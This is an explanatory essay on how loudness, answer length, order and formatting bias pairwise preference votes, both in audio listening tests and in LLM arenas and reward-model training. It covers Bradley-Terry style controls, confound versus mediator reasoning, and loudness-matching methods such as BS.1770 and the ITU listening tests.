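# How loudness, length and other presentation properties bias pairwise preference data

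## What a pairwise preference records and how presentation enters it

A pairwise preference is a person's judgment that one of two items is better, made after seeing or hearing them together or one after the other. Some tests also allow a tie. Audio engineers collect such judgments when they compare loudspeakers or versions of a recording, and AI developers collect them when they compare answers from language models. People are usually asked to judge quality, but the loudness of a sound or the length of a text can also decide their choice.

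When listeners hear the same song twice, the second time slightly louder, and have to pick the better version, their votes will probably not split evenly. The same is probably true when readers choose between two correct answers to a question, one of 40 words and one of 150. The louder of two sounds often seems better whatever the quality of the signal, according to Microsoft's *Louder Sounds Better*. For text, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had language models explain their answers at several lengths; with GPT-3.5 the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, they scored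 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. These ratings of single answers show that length affects judgment, but they only suggest how it affects a choice between two answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

Presentation properties are measurable features of how an item is delivered, such as playback level, length, formatting, order and waiting time. They are distinct from the quality that raters are asked to judge.

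### Why people compare pairs, and what happens to the votes

A rating out of ten is only useful if the raters share a scale, and they generally don't, so one person's seven may be another's nine. Raters don't need a scale to choose between two items. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned such choices into a method of measurement, which product testers use for goods ranging from wine to loudspeakers.

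Rankings of language models use the same method. On the public website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes before the site reveals which models they were. *DSArena* (2026) does this for data science analyses, and the French government runs a general arena called Compar:IA. Developers also use preferences to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then use its scores to train a language model.

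For each comparison, the database holds the two items and a label for the winner, but often no reason for the choice. Without a reason, a voter who picked an item after checking its facts leaves the same entry as one who picked it for its bold headings.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn many such entries into scores, most of these projects use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item gets one number, θ (theta), and the chance that item A beats item B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

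P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) set the average model at 1000 and chose a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On that scale, a θ difference of 0.2 is about 35 points.

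It is tempting to read θ as quality. Strictly, it is a score for getting chosen, and whatever makes people choose an item more often goes into it, volume included. To pull the two apart, one can write presentation into the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γz)

Here z is the difference in some presentation property, A minus B, such as how much louder or longer A is. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly voters respond to one unit of that difference. θA and θB are now the scores with the property's effect removed. If A and B don't differ in the property, z is zero and the model reduces to the plain one. With several properties, each has its own γ and z, and the products γz are added together.

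*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, controls for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time. The aim, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), is to find out what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

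As an invented example, suppose that A is louder or longer than B and that this difference has a modest effect, γz = 0.4.

| Case | θA − θB | γz | A wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quality, equal presentation | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal quality, A louder or longer | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A worse, equal presentation | −0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| A worse, but louder or longer | −0.2 | 0.4 | 55% |

In the last row, A is the worse item but still gets 55% of the votes, so the plain model ranks it first. A 55% share fits a true lead of 0.2 with no presentation effect just as well as a true deficit of 0.2 with a presentation bonus of 0.4. Distinguishing the two requires comparisons in which z varies, such as the same two recordings at other levels, or the same two models on prompts where B writes the longer answer.

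### Noise and bias

Collecting more votes here only makes the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. In the last row of the table, the probability that A leads is about 82% after 100 votes and about 99.9% after 1,000. A typical 95% confidence interval for θA − θB runs from −0.2 to 0.6 at 100 votes, with the true value at its edge, and from 0.08 to 0.32 at 1,000, which excludes the true value. As votes accumulate, the estimate converges on 0.2 instead of the true value.

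Random noise behaves differently. If the two items have equal presentation and a fifth of the voters click at random, A's share rises from 45% to 46%. B still leads by a slightly smaller margin, which will be detectable with enough votes.

The same property can be noise in one test and bias in another. Suppose voters favour whichever item comes first, and this effect is also 0.4. If A always comes first, it wins 55% of comparisons and the ranking is wrong. If a coin flip sets the order, A wins 55% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 35% of the others, or 45% overall, so B correctly ranks higher. Randomizing the order doesn't remove length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

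*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports this kind of pattern in simulated robot tasks. Two standard methods of learning rewards from preferences improved slightly with more data and then plateaued. The paper attributes this to the extra samples reinforcing a reliance on spurious features. That is an interpretation, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

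### Decibels and tokens

The size of z depends on its unit. Sound engineers state differences in level in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of a ratio. For amplitude, the size of the swings in the signal, the difference in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. So 0.2 dB means about 2.3% more amplitude, 1 dB about 12% more, and 6 dB about double. Because the scale is logarithmic, successive gains add, so two gains of 3 dB make 6 dB. Decibels measure the change in the signal, not how much louder it seems to a listener.

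Text length is usually measured in tokens, the chunks in which a language model reads and writes. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages very roughly three quarters of a word. Different models split text differently, so their token counts are not perfectly comparable. In the Compar:IA votes, the median answer was 691 tokens long, and the middle half of the answers were between 380 and 1,138 tokens.

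Twenty extra tokens matter more to a short answer than to a long one. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens then differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by 0.02. Like the decibel, this measure depends only on the ratio of the two quantities. Zilinskas and colleagues instead scale the raw difference by its standard deviation, so the γ values from the two analyses are not directly comparable.

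### How preferences train a reward model and a policy

A reward model is, in effect, a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network in place of the list of scores. Developers gather prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. The network takes in a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score, r(x, y). *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard loss for each pair as −log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)), where yw is the preferred response and yl is the other. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other, so training pushes the network towards ranking pairs as people did. Because the network computes the score from the text, it can also score responses that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning uses this ability to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses,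 the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The standard loss has no γz term, so if longer responses win more often, the network can lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores, whether or not the extra length helped the reader.

### Confound and mediator

Whether length deserves credit depends on how it comes to affect the vote. With an arrow for "affects", there are two simple possibilities:

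- Confound: quality → vote ← playback level
- Mediator: quality → length → vote

In the first diagram, the level depends on someone's volume setting, not on the recording's quality. If A is louder, level is a confound. It affects the votes and differs systematically between the two recordings, so analysts mistake its effect for quality. Playing both at the same level removes the right-hand arrow and keeps the left-hand one, so the votes measure quality better.

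Confounding can also come from the voters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their votes could easily overrate jargon for everybody else.

In the second diagram, answer A wins because it covers a case that answer B leaves out, which takes 60 more words. Length is then a mediator, meaning that quality affects the preference partly through length. Suppose A is better by 0.5 in total, with 0.3 coming from the extra case and the words it takes, and 0.2 from a clearer explanation. A correction that removes everything associated with length would reduce A's lead to 0.2, erasing more than half of its real advantage.

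Adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate an effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer with smoking as a mediator. Education reduced smoking, which prevented some cancers, but raised the risk by other routes. Its total effect was to raise the risk by 2 percentage points. After adjusting for smoking, the estimate rose to 13 points, because the adjustment removed the protective route and left the harmful ones. Similarly, a thorough answer might gain votes for its content but lose some because its length tires the reader. Holding length fixed would then make thoroughness look more popular than it is. Smit and colleagues also warn that on the log-odds scale, which Bradley-Terry scores use, adjusting for a variable can change the other estimates even if that variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

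Whether a variable is a confound or a mediator can depend on the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes this general pattern, which also applies to answers. An answer's completeness affects its length, and both affect the vote. An analyst estimating the effect of length on votes has to adjust for completeness, which is a confound. If the question is instead how completeness affects votes, the analyst must not adjust for length, because it is a mediator.

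Researchers cannot tell from the votes which case applies, because mediators and confounds look the same in terms of statistical association, as *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* points out. They have to decide on other grounds, and they disagree. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats response length as a spurious factor, to which a reward model should be insensitive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat it as a feature that can determine a response's reward, and note that the best degree of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing. The second view seems closer to how people use text. Li and colleagues control for length, but concede that step-by-step working on a reasoning question may make an answer both better and longer.

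*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites some evidence of the damage, from work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weaken the link between reward and length. Both methods made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences and more than doubled its failures on length-sensitive prompts, where annotators favour the longer response. But even a perfect correction would lower this accuracy somewhat, because the votes used to measure it contain the bias.

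An experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend for formatting, would separate the two cases. This is easy to do for playback level, since only the volume has to change, but much harder for length, because extra words nearly always add something to an answer or change what it says.

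## How loudness changes what listeners prefer

Turning up the volume raises every part of a recording by the same number of decibels, but it changes the balance that a listener hears between bass, voices and cymbals. This is probably one reason the louder of two identical recordings can seem better.

### What gain changes besides volume

People hear low notes less well than middle ones, but the gap narrows as the sound level rises. Researchers describe this with equal-loudness contours, curves connecting tones of different pitch that listeners judge equally loud. The current standard is the International Organization for Standardization's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023). It gives loudness level in phons, where a tone of 60 phons sounds as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB.

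The standard includes a formula that converts a tone's level into phons. If the level rises from 70 to 80 dB, a 1,000 Hz tone gains 10 phons by definition. By the formula, a bass tone at 63 Hz gains about 15 phons and a treble tone at 10,000 Hz about 11. Hi-fi writers often mention bass and treble together. The online guide *How To Do A Proper Listening*, for example, correctly says that both become more prominent at higher volumes, but on the current curves nearly all of the change is in the bass.

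Older articles can exaggerate even the bass effect. In *The Effect of Sound Intensity Level on Judgment of "Tonal Range"* (1951), the psychologist Stephen Stuntz used curves from 1933 to estimate that raising a 125 Hz tone from 50 to 75 dB makes it more than 90 times as loud. Under the current formula, the same change raises the tone from about 27 to 59 phons, which is closer to a tenfold increase by the usual rule that loudness doubles every 10 phons. The curves are now more stable. *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition* (Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata, 2024) puts the largest difference between the last two editions at 0.6 dB.

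The contours describe pure tones heard from straight ahead by people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing. Listening to music in a living room doesn't match those conditions, so I trust the direction of the effect more than the exact numbers.

Gain also brings in sounds that were inaudible before. In ISO's table the threshold of hearing is 2.4 dB at 1,000 Hz but 37.5 dB at 63 Hz. A faint bass note at 35 dB is therefore silent to a typical listener, and 6 dB of gain makes it audible. Background noise has a similar effect at other pitches. Suppose that the noise of a room hides the last part of an echo. Turning up the music raises the echo but not the noise of the room, so more of the echo comes through. (Hiss in the recording itself rises along with everything else.)

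A sound partly hidden by noise also grows louder unusually fast as its level rises, an effect called loudness recruitment. Schlauch (1994) measured this in three listeners with normal hearing, using broadband noise. In the noise, they needed larger differences in level to notice a change than they did in quiet.

Listeners describe these changes in words that sound like praise. Bouska's *In Double Blind testing, is louder perceived as better?* quotes a summary of the evidence by Alf Gabrielsson, a Swedish psychologist of sound quality, who wrote that a higher level usually increases perceived fullness, spaciousness and nearness, along with sharpness and brightness. Gabrielsson's *Perceived sound quality of reproductions with different frequency responses and sound levels* (1990) reports an experiment in which fourteen people with normal hearing listened through earphones to a female voice,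 jazz and pink noise (a steady hiss with equal energy in each octave), with four frequency responses and at two levels. They rated each version for fidelity and on seven scales such as clarity, fullness and nearness. Ratings differed significantly on every scale because of frequency response, level or both.

A listener who hears more fullness and space in recording A than in recording B may be hearing a real difference that comes from A being played louder. Recording B would gain the same qualities if it were turned up, so they shouldn't be credited to recording A itself.

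### The smallest difference listeners can detect

For a steady 1,000 Hz tone, the smallest detectable change in level averages 0.9 dB for quiet tones and 0.6 dB for louder ones. These averages come from six older studies, whose results differ quite a lot. Changes are harder to detect in music because its level is always varying.

In *Difference Limen for Level of Music*, Davies measured the smallest level difference that trained listeners noticed in music played over stereo loudspeakers in a listening room. Listeners heard an excerpt at two levels and said whether they noticed a difference. A computer adjusted the difference according to their answers until it had located each person's threshold to within 0.5 dB. The average threshold was 1.5 dB when the music played at 65 dB, and 2.1 dB at 70 and 80 dB. Acousticians had commonly assumed about 1 dB.

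Davies also expected that people would detect changes more easily in music with a narrower gap between loud and quiet passages, but compressing the music made no significant difference. A rock track gave a lower threshold (1.4 dB) than Elgar (2.5 dB) or Mozart (2.6 dB), though this difference was not significant either. Only four to seven people completed each part of the experiment, so it could easily have missed real effects.

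People who are guessing most of the time can still be right slightly more often than chance, so a loudness difference below the detection threshold could in principle change a few votes. Listeners can also detect a difference without recognising what it is. A participant in the forum thread *What is the "just noticeable difference" in audio loudness?* reports that people can pick out broad differences in frequency response of 0.25 dB in pink noise, but hear them as different, not necessarily as louder. A listener who doesn't realise that A is louder can't try to allow for it, and may well put the difference down to quality.

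### Experiments on level and preference

There is less direct evidence that people choose the louder sound than people often assume. Bouska looked for published experiments and found mostly stories about salesmen who turn up the volume on the more expensive equipment. Some experiments do exist, and the most informative is one of the oldest.

In 1945 Eisenberg and Chinn asked ordinary listeners to compare passages of music played at 50, 60 or 70 dB and filtered to a wide, medium or narrow frequency range. Stuntz later reanalysed their results and found that nine of the twenty comparisons showed a preference significant at the 1% level. In four of those nine, all using classical music, the passages differed only in level.

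| Range of frequencies | Levels compared | Preferred level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide (40–10,000 Hz) | 50 and 60 dB | 60 dB |
| Wide (40–10,000 Hz) | 60 and 70 dB | 70 dB |
| Narrow (150–4,900 Hz) | 50 and 60 dB | 60 dB |
| Narrow (150–4,900 Hz) | 60 and 70 dB | 60 dB |

The louder version won three times out of four. Stuntz's explanation is that a higher level widens the range of frequencies people hear, so a louder passage seems to come from better equipment. This fits the first three rows. In the last row, the louder version again had the wider audible range but lost, so range alone can't explain the results. Perhaps narrow-range sound is unpleasant at 70 dB.

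Listeners preferred classical music with the narrow range to the wide range both when the narrow version was louder (70 dB against 60 dB) and when it was quieter (60 dB against 70 dB). They may just have liked the narrow range, so the first result is not clear evidence that level can outweigh the filter. The levels were 10 dB apart, far more than the small mismatches that worry audio engineers.

When two equivalent loudspeakers play at different levels, listeners can prefer the louder one. *A comparative study on different assessment procedures applied to loudspeaker sound quality* (Koehl and Paquier, 2013) cites Gabrielsson, Rosenberg and Sjögren (1974) for this finding.

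Koehl and Paquier themselves tested whether the usual laboratory procedure gives the same answers as one closer to how a customer might try out loudspeakers. Their 48 listeners, most of them students of sound engineering, compared four hidden loudspeakers in pairs and marked which they preferred and how strongly. Everyone did this in three ways:

- They heard 5-second excerpts one after the other, at matched loudness.
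- They switched freely between the loudspeakers during 30-second excerpts, at matched loudness.
- They switched freely during 30-second excerpts and set the level of each loudspeaker themselves, within 6 dB either side of the matched level.

To encourage listeners to use the controls in the last procedure, the experimenters started the two volume faders at random positions.

The ratings were mostly stable across procedures, and one loudspeaker came last under all of them. Across all the music, the other three were statistically indistinguishable at matched loudness, but when listeners set their own levels, which is a more natural procedure, one of the three scored significantly higher than the other two.

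Koehl and Paquier argue that loudness doesn't explain the result, because listeners on average set all four loudspeakers to about the same level. They suggest that choosing a comfortable level helped people hear small differences. I find this plausible but not conclusive. Individual settings varied with a standard deviation of about 3 dB even after allowing for loudspeaker, position and music. Part of that variation is some people liking everything louder, but part may be differences in level within a pair. I can't tell from the averages whether listeners tended to prefer the louder loudspeaker in each pair.

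In the same experiment, the position of the loudspeakers had a clearer effect on preference. Listeners gave higher ratings to loudspeakers in front of them than to those at the sides, and position explained almost three quarters as much of the variation in ratings as the choice of loudspeaker did. Koehl and Paquier rotated the loudspeakers through all 24 possible arrangements, so this effect didn't favour any one loudspeaker.

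### The 0.2 dB claim

Audio enthusiasts often repeat a much stronger claim, that a 0.2 dB difference is enough to make people prefer the louder sound without noticing that it is louder. If this were true, listeners couldn't correct the bias by paying attention.

The original source of the claim is unclear, and people who repeat it don't usually cite an experiment on preference. My best guess is that the number comes from arguments about blind testing in the early 1980s. Lipshitz and Vanderkooy (1981), in *The Great Debate*, discussed whether differences between audio components matter, and Clark (1982), in *High-Resolution Subjective Testing Using a Double-Blind Comparator*, suggested standards for matching the responses of the devices under test. Such tests measure whether people can tell two devices apart. Hi-fi writers have also cited 0.2 dB as a difference that people could hear in controlled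 tests. "Listeners can detect 0.2 dB" could easily have turned into "listeners prefer whatever is 0.2 dB louder", especially among people who already knew the salesman's trick.

The number also varies between accounts. In a post to a Linux audio mailing list, Anahata (2004) quotes and agrees with Mark Knecht's claim that inexperienced listeners often prefer the louder of two identical mixes when the difference is 1 or 2 dB. This is also an anecdote, but a more believable one, because 1 or 2 dB is about the threshold that Davies measured for music.

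The mechanisms above give little support to the smaller figure of 0.2 dB. At 70 dB, a gain of that size adds 0.2 phons to a 1,000 Hz tone and about 0.3 phons to a 63 Hz tone. The bass therefore gains only about 0.1 phons relative to the midrange, which seems too little to make a recording sound noticeably fuller.

None of this disproves the claim, and an ordinary listening test couldn't either. If a 0.2 dB difference raised the louder sound's share of the votes from 50% to 52%, an experimenter would need about 4,900 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Koehl and Paquier's listeners made 864 comparisons under each procedure. A much smaller test would detect a strong preference at 0.2 dB, but I know of no test that has found one.

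So the 0.2 dB figure has, at most, a detection threshold to support it. Engineers should still match levels more closely than this, because matching takes little effort and collecting more votes doesn't remove even a small bias. But 0.2 dB is better understood as a safety margin than as a difference known to change preferences.

### The favoured listening level

Louder audio sounds better to listeners only up to a preferred level, and beyond that it sounds worse.

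Laumann, Fastl and colleagues, in *Loudness Evaluation of Various Musical Genres and Types of Listening Behavior*, played 60 five-second pieces of music to 88 people in a lecture hall at Osaka University. Each piece was played at 60, 65, 70 and 75 dB, in random order. The listeners rated each one on a scale from too soft to too loud, and also rated how much they liked the music. On average, they judged the level about right at 65.1 dB.

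People who liked a piece preferred it slightly louder, at 65.5 dB on average, compared with 64.1 dB for people who didn't. In every genre, the less people liked a piece, the lower the level they preferred. Liking a piece probably made people want it louder, whereas in a comparison test, loudness affects which option people prefer. The effect also seems to depend more on the person than on the piece, because pieces that were more popular overall did not have systematically higher preferred levels.

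Listeners in Koehl and Paquier's experiment preferred much higher levels. Three experts first chose levels between about 73 and 81 dB, depending on the music, and the participants then raised them by as much as 2.2 dB on average. The two studies measured level differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of around 10 dB is too large to ignore. The listeners, rooms and music also differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

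The formula in the previous section treats the effect of presentation as γz, a constant times the difference between the two items. This is too simple when listeners favour a particular level. For the narrow-range music in the table above, listeners' preference rose when the level went from 50 to 60 dB and fell when it went from 60 to 70 dB, so no single γ fits both changes. To correct votes for loudness, an analyst needs to know the level of each item, not just the difference between them.

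Most of this evidence also comes from short clips. The longest excerpts in Koehl and Paquier's tests lasted about half a minute, so the tests don't show whether people would still prefer the louder version after an hour. Listeners who switch between two versions may also like the louder one partly because of the contrast with the quieter one. At home, people usually hear one version at a time and set the volume to suit themselves.

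## How listening tests match loudness

Playback level is one of the few presentation properties that an experimenter can easily equalise, because changing the gain doesn't alter the content of a recording. Experimenters usually measure the loudness of each clip, calculate and apply the gain needed to make the clips equally loud, check the level at the listener's ears, and then run the comparison blind. The calculation is exact, so most errors come from the playback equipment and from the loudness measurement, since a meter only approximates what people hear.

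### Measuring each clip

Traditional meters on mixing desks follow the average or the peaks of the electrical signal. According to Free TV Australia's *OP 59 Measurement and Management of Loudness for TV Broadcasting* (2018), these designs are about 70 years old and don't measure perceived loudness accurately, especially after dynamic range compression, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages. Two clips with identical peaks can differ a lot in loudness.

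Engineers now mostly use ITU-R BS.1770, a method that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, developed with the help of extensive listening tests. It gives loudness in LUFS, loudness units relative to full scale, where full scale is the largest value that a digital file can hold. Readings are normally negative, and a difference of one unit equals 1 dB of gain. The calculation goes like this:

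1. Filter each channel. The filter, known as K-weighting, raises frequencies above roughly 2,000 Hz by up to 4 dB, to allow for the acoustic effect of the head, and reduces deep bass.
2. Divide the filtered signal into blocks of 400 milliseconds, starting a new block every 100 milliseconds.
3. In each block, square the samples of each channel and take their average. This mean square, zᵢ for channel i, measures the channel's power.
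4. Add up the channels and convert the sum to decibels: L = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(Σ Gᵢzᵢ). The weight Gᵢ is 1 for the left, right and centre channels and 1.41 for surround channels.
5. Discard every block below −70 LUFS (the absolute gate). Average the power of the other blocks, and also discard those more than 10 units below that average (the relative gate).
6. Average the power of the blocks that remain, and convert it with the same formula.

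The constant −0.691 cancels the filter's small boost to a 1,000 Hz tone. At full scale in one channel, this tone has a mean square of 0.5 and reads −3.0 LUFS.

The gates keep silence from lowering the measured loudness. Ten seconds of music followed by ten seconds of silence has half the average power of the music alone. Without the gates, the measurement would be 3 units too low, and an engineer who relied on it would play the music 3 dB too loud.

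The formula adds the channels together, so a mono file reads 3 units lower than a stereo file with the same signal in both channels, even though the two sound identical if the mono file plays at full level through both loudspeakers. It is safest to convert all clips to the same format before measuring them.

### Computing and applying the gain

Suppose clip A measures −9.0 LUFS and clip B measures −14.3 LUFS. To match B, clip A needs a gain of −14.3 − (−9.0) = −5.3 dB, so the software multiplies every sample of A by 10^(−5.3/20) = 0.54. This multiplies the power by 0.295, which lowers the reading by 5.3 units, and both clips now measure −14.3 LUFS.

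Turning the louder clip down is usually better than turning the quieter one up. If the highest peaks of B are 2 dB below full scale, a gain of 5.3 dB would push them 3.3 dB past the limit. The software would then have to cut the peaks off, which distorts the sound, or compress them, and either would change the clip that listeners are supposed to judge.

If the meter rounds to 0.1 LUFS, each reading can be off by up to 0.05, so rounding adds at most 0.1 dB to the mismatch, which is within even the 0.2 dB margin that audio enthusiasts ask for. It is less certain that the clips sound equally loud.

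### Matching by ear

Listeners can also match the loudness themselves. In two ITU guides to listening tests, a group of skilled listeners adjusts the loudness of each excerpt before the test and agrees on the relative levels. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015) covers very small defects, and *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (BS.1534, 2015) covers more obvious ones.

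Skilled listeners don't agree very closely when they match loudness. Skovenborg, Quesnel and Nielsen (2004), in *Loudness Assessment of Music and Speech*, had eight graduate students of sound recording turn a knob until one clip sounded as loud as another. The pairs came from 147 clips of speech, music and test sounds. When two listeners matched the same pair, their settings differed by less than 2.08 dB in half the cases and by less than 4.20 dB in 95%. The average listener in Davies's experiments noticed level changes of about 1.5 to 2 dB in music, so a match that satisfies one expert may leave a difference that someone else can hear.

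Averaging over listeners makes the loudness match more precise. The settings for a pair typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 dB, so the mean of eight independent listeners would have a standard error of about 0.6 dB. Reducing that to 0.2 dB would take more than 70 listeners. Part of the spread comes from real differences in how loud people find a given sound, so no single gain is right for all of them.

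Averaging doesn't remove errors caused by habits that listeners share. Some people always finish with a small upward turn of the knob, which sets the adjustable clip too loud, and others turn the knob too far in whichever direction they are adjusting. To counter these biases, Skovenborg and colleagues varied which clip of a pair was adjustable and shifted its starting level by a random amount of up to 6 dB.

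When listeners match loudness by adjusting a sound's level, the result can depend on whether they adjust it upward or downward. In *Robustness of an Equal Loudness Paradigm to Stimuli, Environment and Participants*, Geluykens, Müllner and colleagues (2025) asked people to adjust a steady noise until it was as loud as a recording of an outdoor sound. They report that in their earlier work the final level differed by more than 4 dB between the two directions. In the new tests, listeners therefore matched every pair twice, starting once from 16 dB below the recording and once from 16 dB above it. The average of the two settings is correct if the errors in the two directions are equal and opposite.

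Geluykens and colleagues found no significant difference in the levels people set between two laboratories, between acoustics experts and other people, or between a laboratory and a conference room where people used their own laptops and headphones. The result for experts is weak evidence, because they set the noise 2.8 dB higher on average and the test had only an estimated 31% chance of detecting a real effect, according to a note in the paper. The conference-room comparison is more reassuring, since the average settings in the laboratory and the conference room were only 0.4 dB apart.

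When there are many clips, the experimenter also has to choose which ones to match with each other. The simplest plan is to match them all to one reference sound. Skovenborg and Nielsen (2004), in *Evaluation of Designs for Loudness-Matching Experiments*, tested such plans on data from a pilot study in which four listeners had matched every possible pair of 20 sounds. Their standard was the set of loudness levels that best fitted all of a listener's matches. The typical estimate was 1.11 dB away from this standard when a 1,000 Hz tone was the only reference, and 0.69 dB away when pink noise was. The tone is probably a poor reference because its frequency range is so narrow. In the larger experiment with 147 clips, 24% of the 50 pairs that listeners disagreed on most included the tone.

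Balanced designs, which have no fixed reference, worked better still. Every clip appears about equally often, and listeners match it with several different clips. Each match estimates the difference between two loudness levels, and a regression finds the levels that best fit all the matches, much as the Bradley-Terry model finds scores from votes. With 70 matches per listener, 99% of the balanced designs were more accurate than the pink-noise plan with 40 matches. Skovenborg and Nielsen acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from the extra matches rather than the balance. Going from about 80 matches to all 190 possible pairs improved accuracy only a little.

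### Checking the level at the listener's ears

Two matched files can still reach the listener at different levels, for example because the player applies its own volume correction or because the clips come from different loudspeakers. The experimenter therefore plays a test signal and measures it where the listener will sit. ITU's two guides set these limits:

| What the experimenter controls | Limit |
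| --- | --- |
| Level of each playback channel, for a test signal 18 dB below full scale | 78 dBA, ±0.25 dB |
| A listener's own change of volume during a session (BS.1534) | within ±4 dB of the reference level |
| A listener's change of level within one test item (BS.1534) | not allowed |
| Difference in frequency response between loudspeakers, 250 to 2,000 Hz | preferably at most 1 dB |

The unit dBA measures sound pressure in decibels after a filter reduces the bass. A listener may adjust the volume for the whole session because this changes every version equally, but adjusting it partway through an item would undo the loudness match.

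The 0.25 dB tolerance applies to the equipment. ITU sets no tolerance for the match between excerpts and asks the skilled listeners to reach a consensus. Given how much the experts in the 2004 experiment disagreed, a small group's consensus could easily be wrong by 1 dB.

Since the 1940s, researchers have reported that a headphone must produce about 6 dB more sound pressure at the eardrum than a loudspeaker to seem equally loud. Denk, Kohnen and colleagues (2021), in *The “Missing 6 dB” Revisited*, tested this with up to 40 listeners in four rooms at two sites. Listeners heard a noise from a loudspeaker, put on headphones, and said which of the two was louder. Software adjusted the headphone level until the two sounded equally loud, and the researchers worked out the levels at each person's eardrums.

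When the headphones sent the same signal to both ears, narrow bands of noise below 4,000 Hz needed 3 to 7 dB more level from the headphones than from the loudspeaker to sound equally loud. Broadband noise needed no extra level. The cause of the gap is still unclear. In a normal room, echoes make the sound at the two ears slightly different, and the gap tended to shrink when the headphone signals differed in the same way. Expectation may also play a part, because these listeners always knew which device was playing. Two earlier studies found no gap when the headphones reproduced a loudspeaker's exact waveforms at the eardrum and listeners couldn't tell which was playing.

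Switching between loudspeakers and headphones can change the loudness of some sounds more than others. This matters in a preference test even though both clips normally play through the same device, because clips matched on one device may not match on the other. For example, a low drone and a full orchestra matched on loudspeakers could be several decibels apart on headphones. ITU forbids using both loudspeakers and headphones within one BS.1534 session. For headphone tests under BS.1116, ITU has the listener sit at the reference position in front of the loudspeakers, so that the headphones can be set to the same loudness by ear.

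### The blind comparison

Matching loudness removes only one source of bias. Listeners may also prefer a clip because they can see that it comes from the more expensive amplifier. A double-blind test prevents this by hiding which clip is which from both the listener and the person running the session. If listeners tend to favour the first clip or the one labelled A, random order keeps that advantage from always going to the same amplifier. Tests with these controls still need to match loudness, because neither control corrects a difference in level.

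An ABX trial tests whether people can hear a difference between two clips, not which clip is better. The listener can play clip A, clip B and a clip X, which is a copy of A or B chosen at random, and has to say which one X matches. A listener who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right on each trial, and only a 3.8% chance of getting 12 or more right out of 16. Clark's 1982 double-blind comparator, mentioned earlier, was a device for running these trials. ABX is useless without level matching, because if A is noticeably louder than B, a listener can identify X by its loudness every time, even if the clips are otherwise identical.

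In a BS.1116 test, the listener compares three versions of an excerpt. One is the original, labelled as the reference. The other two are the processed version and a hidden copy of the original, in random order. The listener grades how much each of these two differs from the reference, on a scale from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The processed version's score is the difference between the two grades, so a listener who grades both harshly doesn't lower it.

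The reference also changes how loudness affects scores. BS.1116 counts any audible difference from the original as a defect, so a version that is too loud should lose marks. In a pairwise preference test, listeners have no original to compare against, and the same extra level can win votes.

BS.1534 describes a test, usually called MUSHRA, for more obvious defects. Listeners switch freely between up to 12 versions of an excerpt and score each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least two deliberately poor copies called anchors. One anchor has nothing above 3,500 Hz, so it sounds dull, and another has nothing above 7,000 Hz. The anchors give all listeners the same examples of poor sound, so they use the scale more consistently. Scores for the anchors also show whether someone is listening carefully.

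Tests use these hidden items to screen listeners. The ITU recommends excluding a MUSHRA listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or who scores the 7,000 Hz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If more than a quarter of the listeners score the anchor that highly on an excerpt, the excerpt is probably at fault, so nobody is excluded because of it. BS.1116 uses a statistical test of whether each listener can tell the processed versions from the hidden original.

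ITU says that dropping listeners because their answers are far from the average is "never justifiable". If most people favour the louder clip, removing those who disagree would make the bias look stronger and more reliable. The recommended screening selects people who can hear defects, but there is no reason to think these people are less likely to prefer a louder sound.

### Where a match on the meter fails

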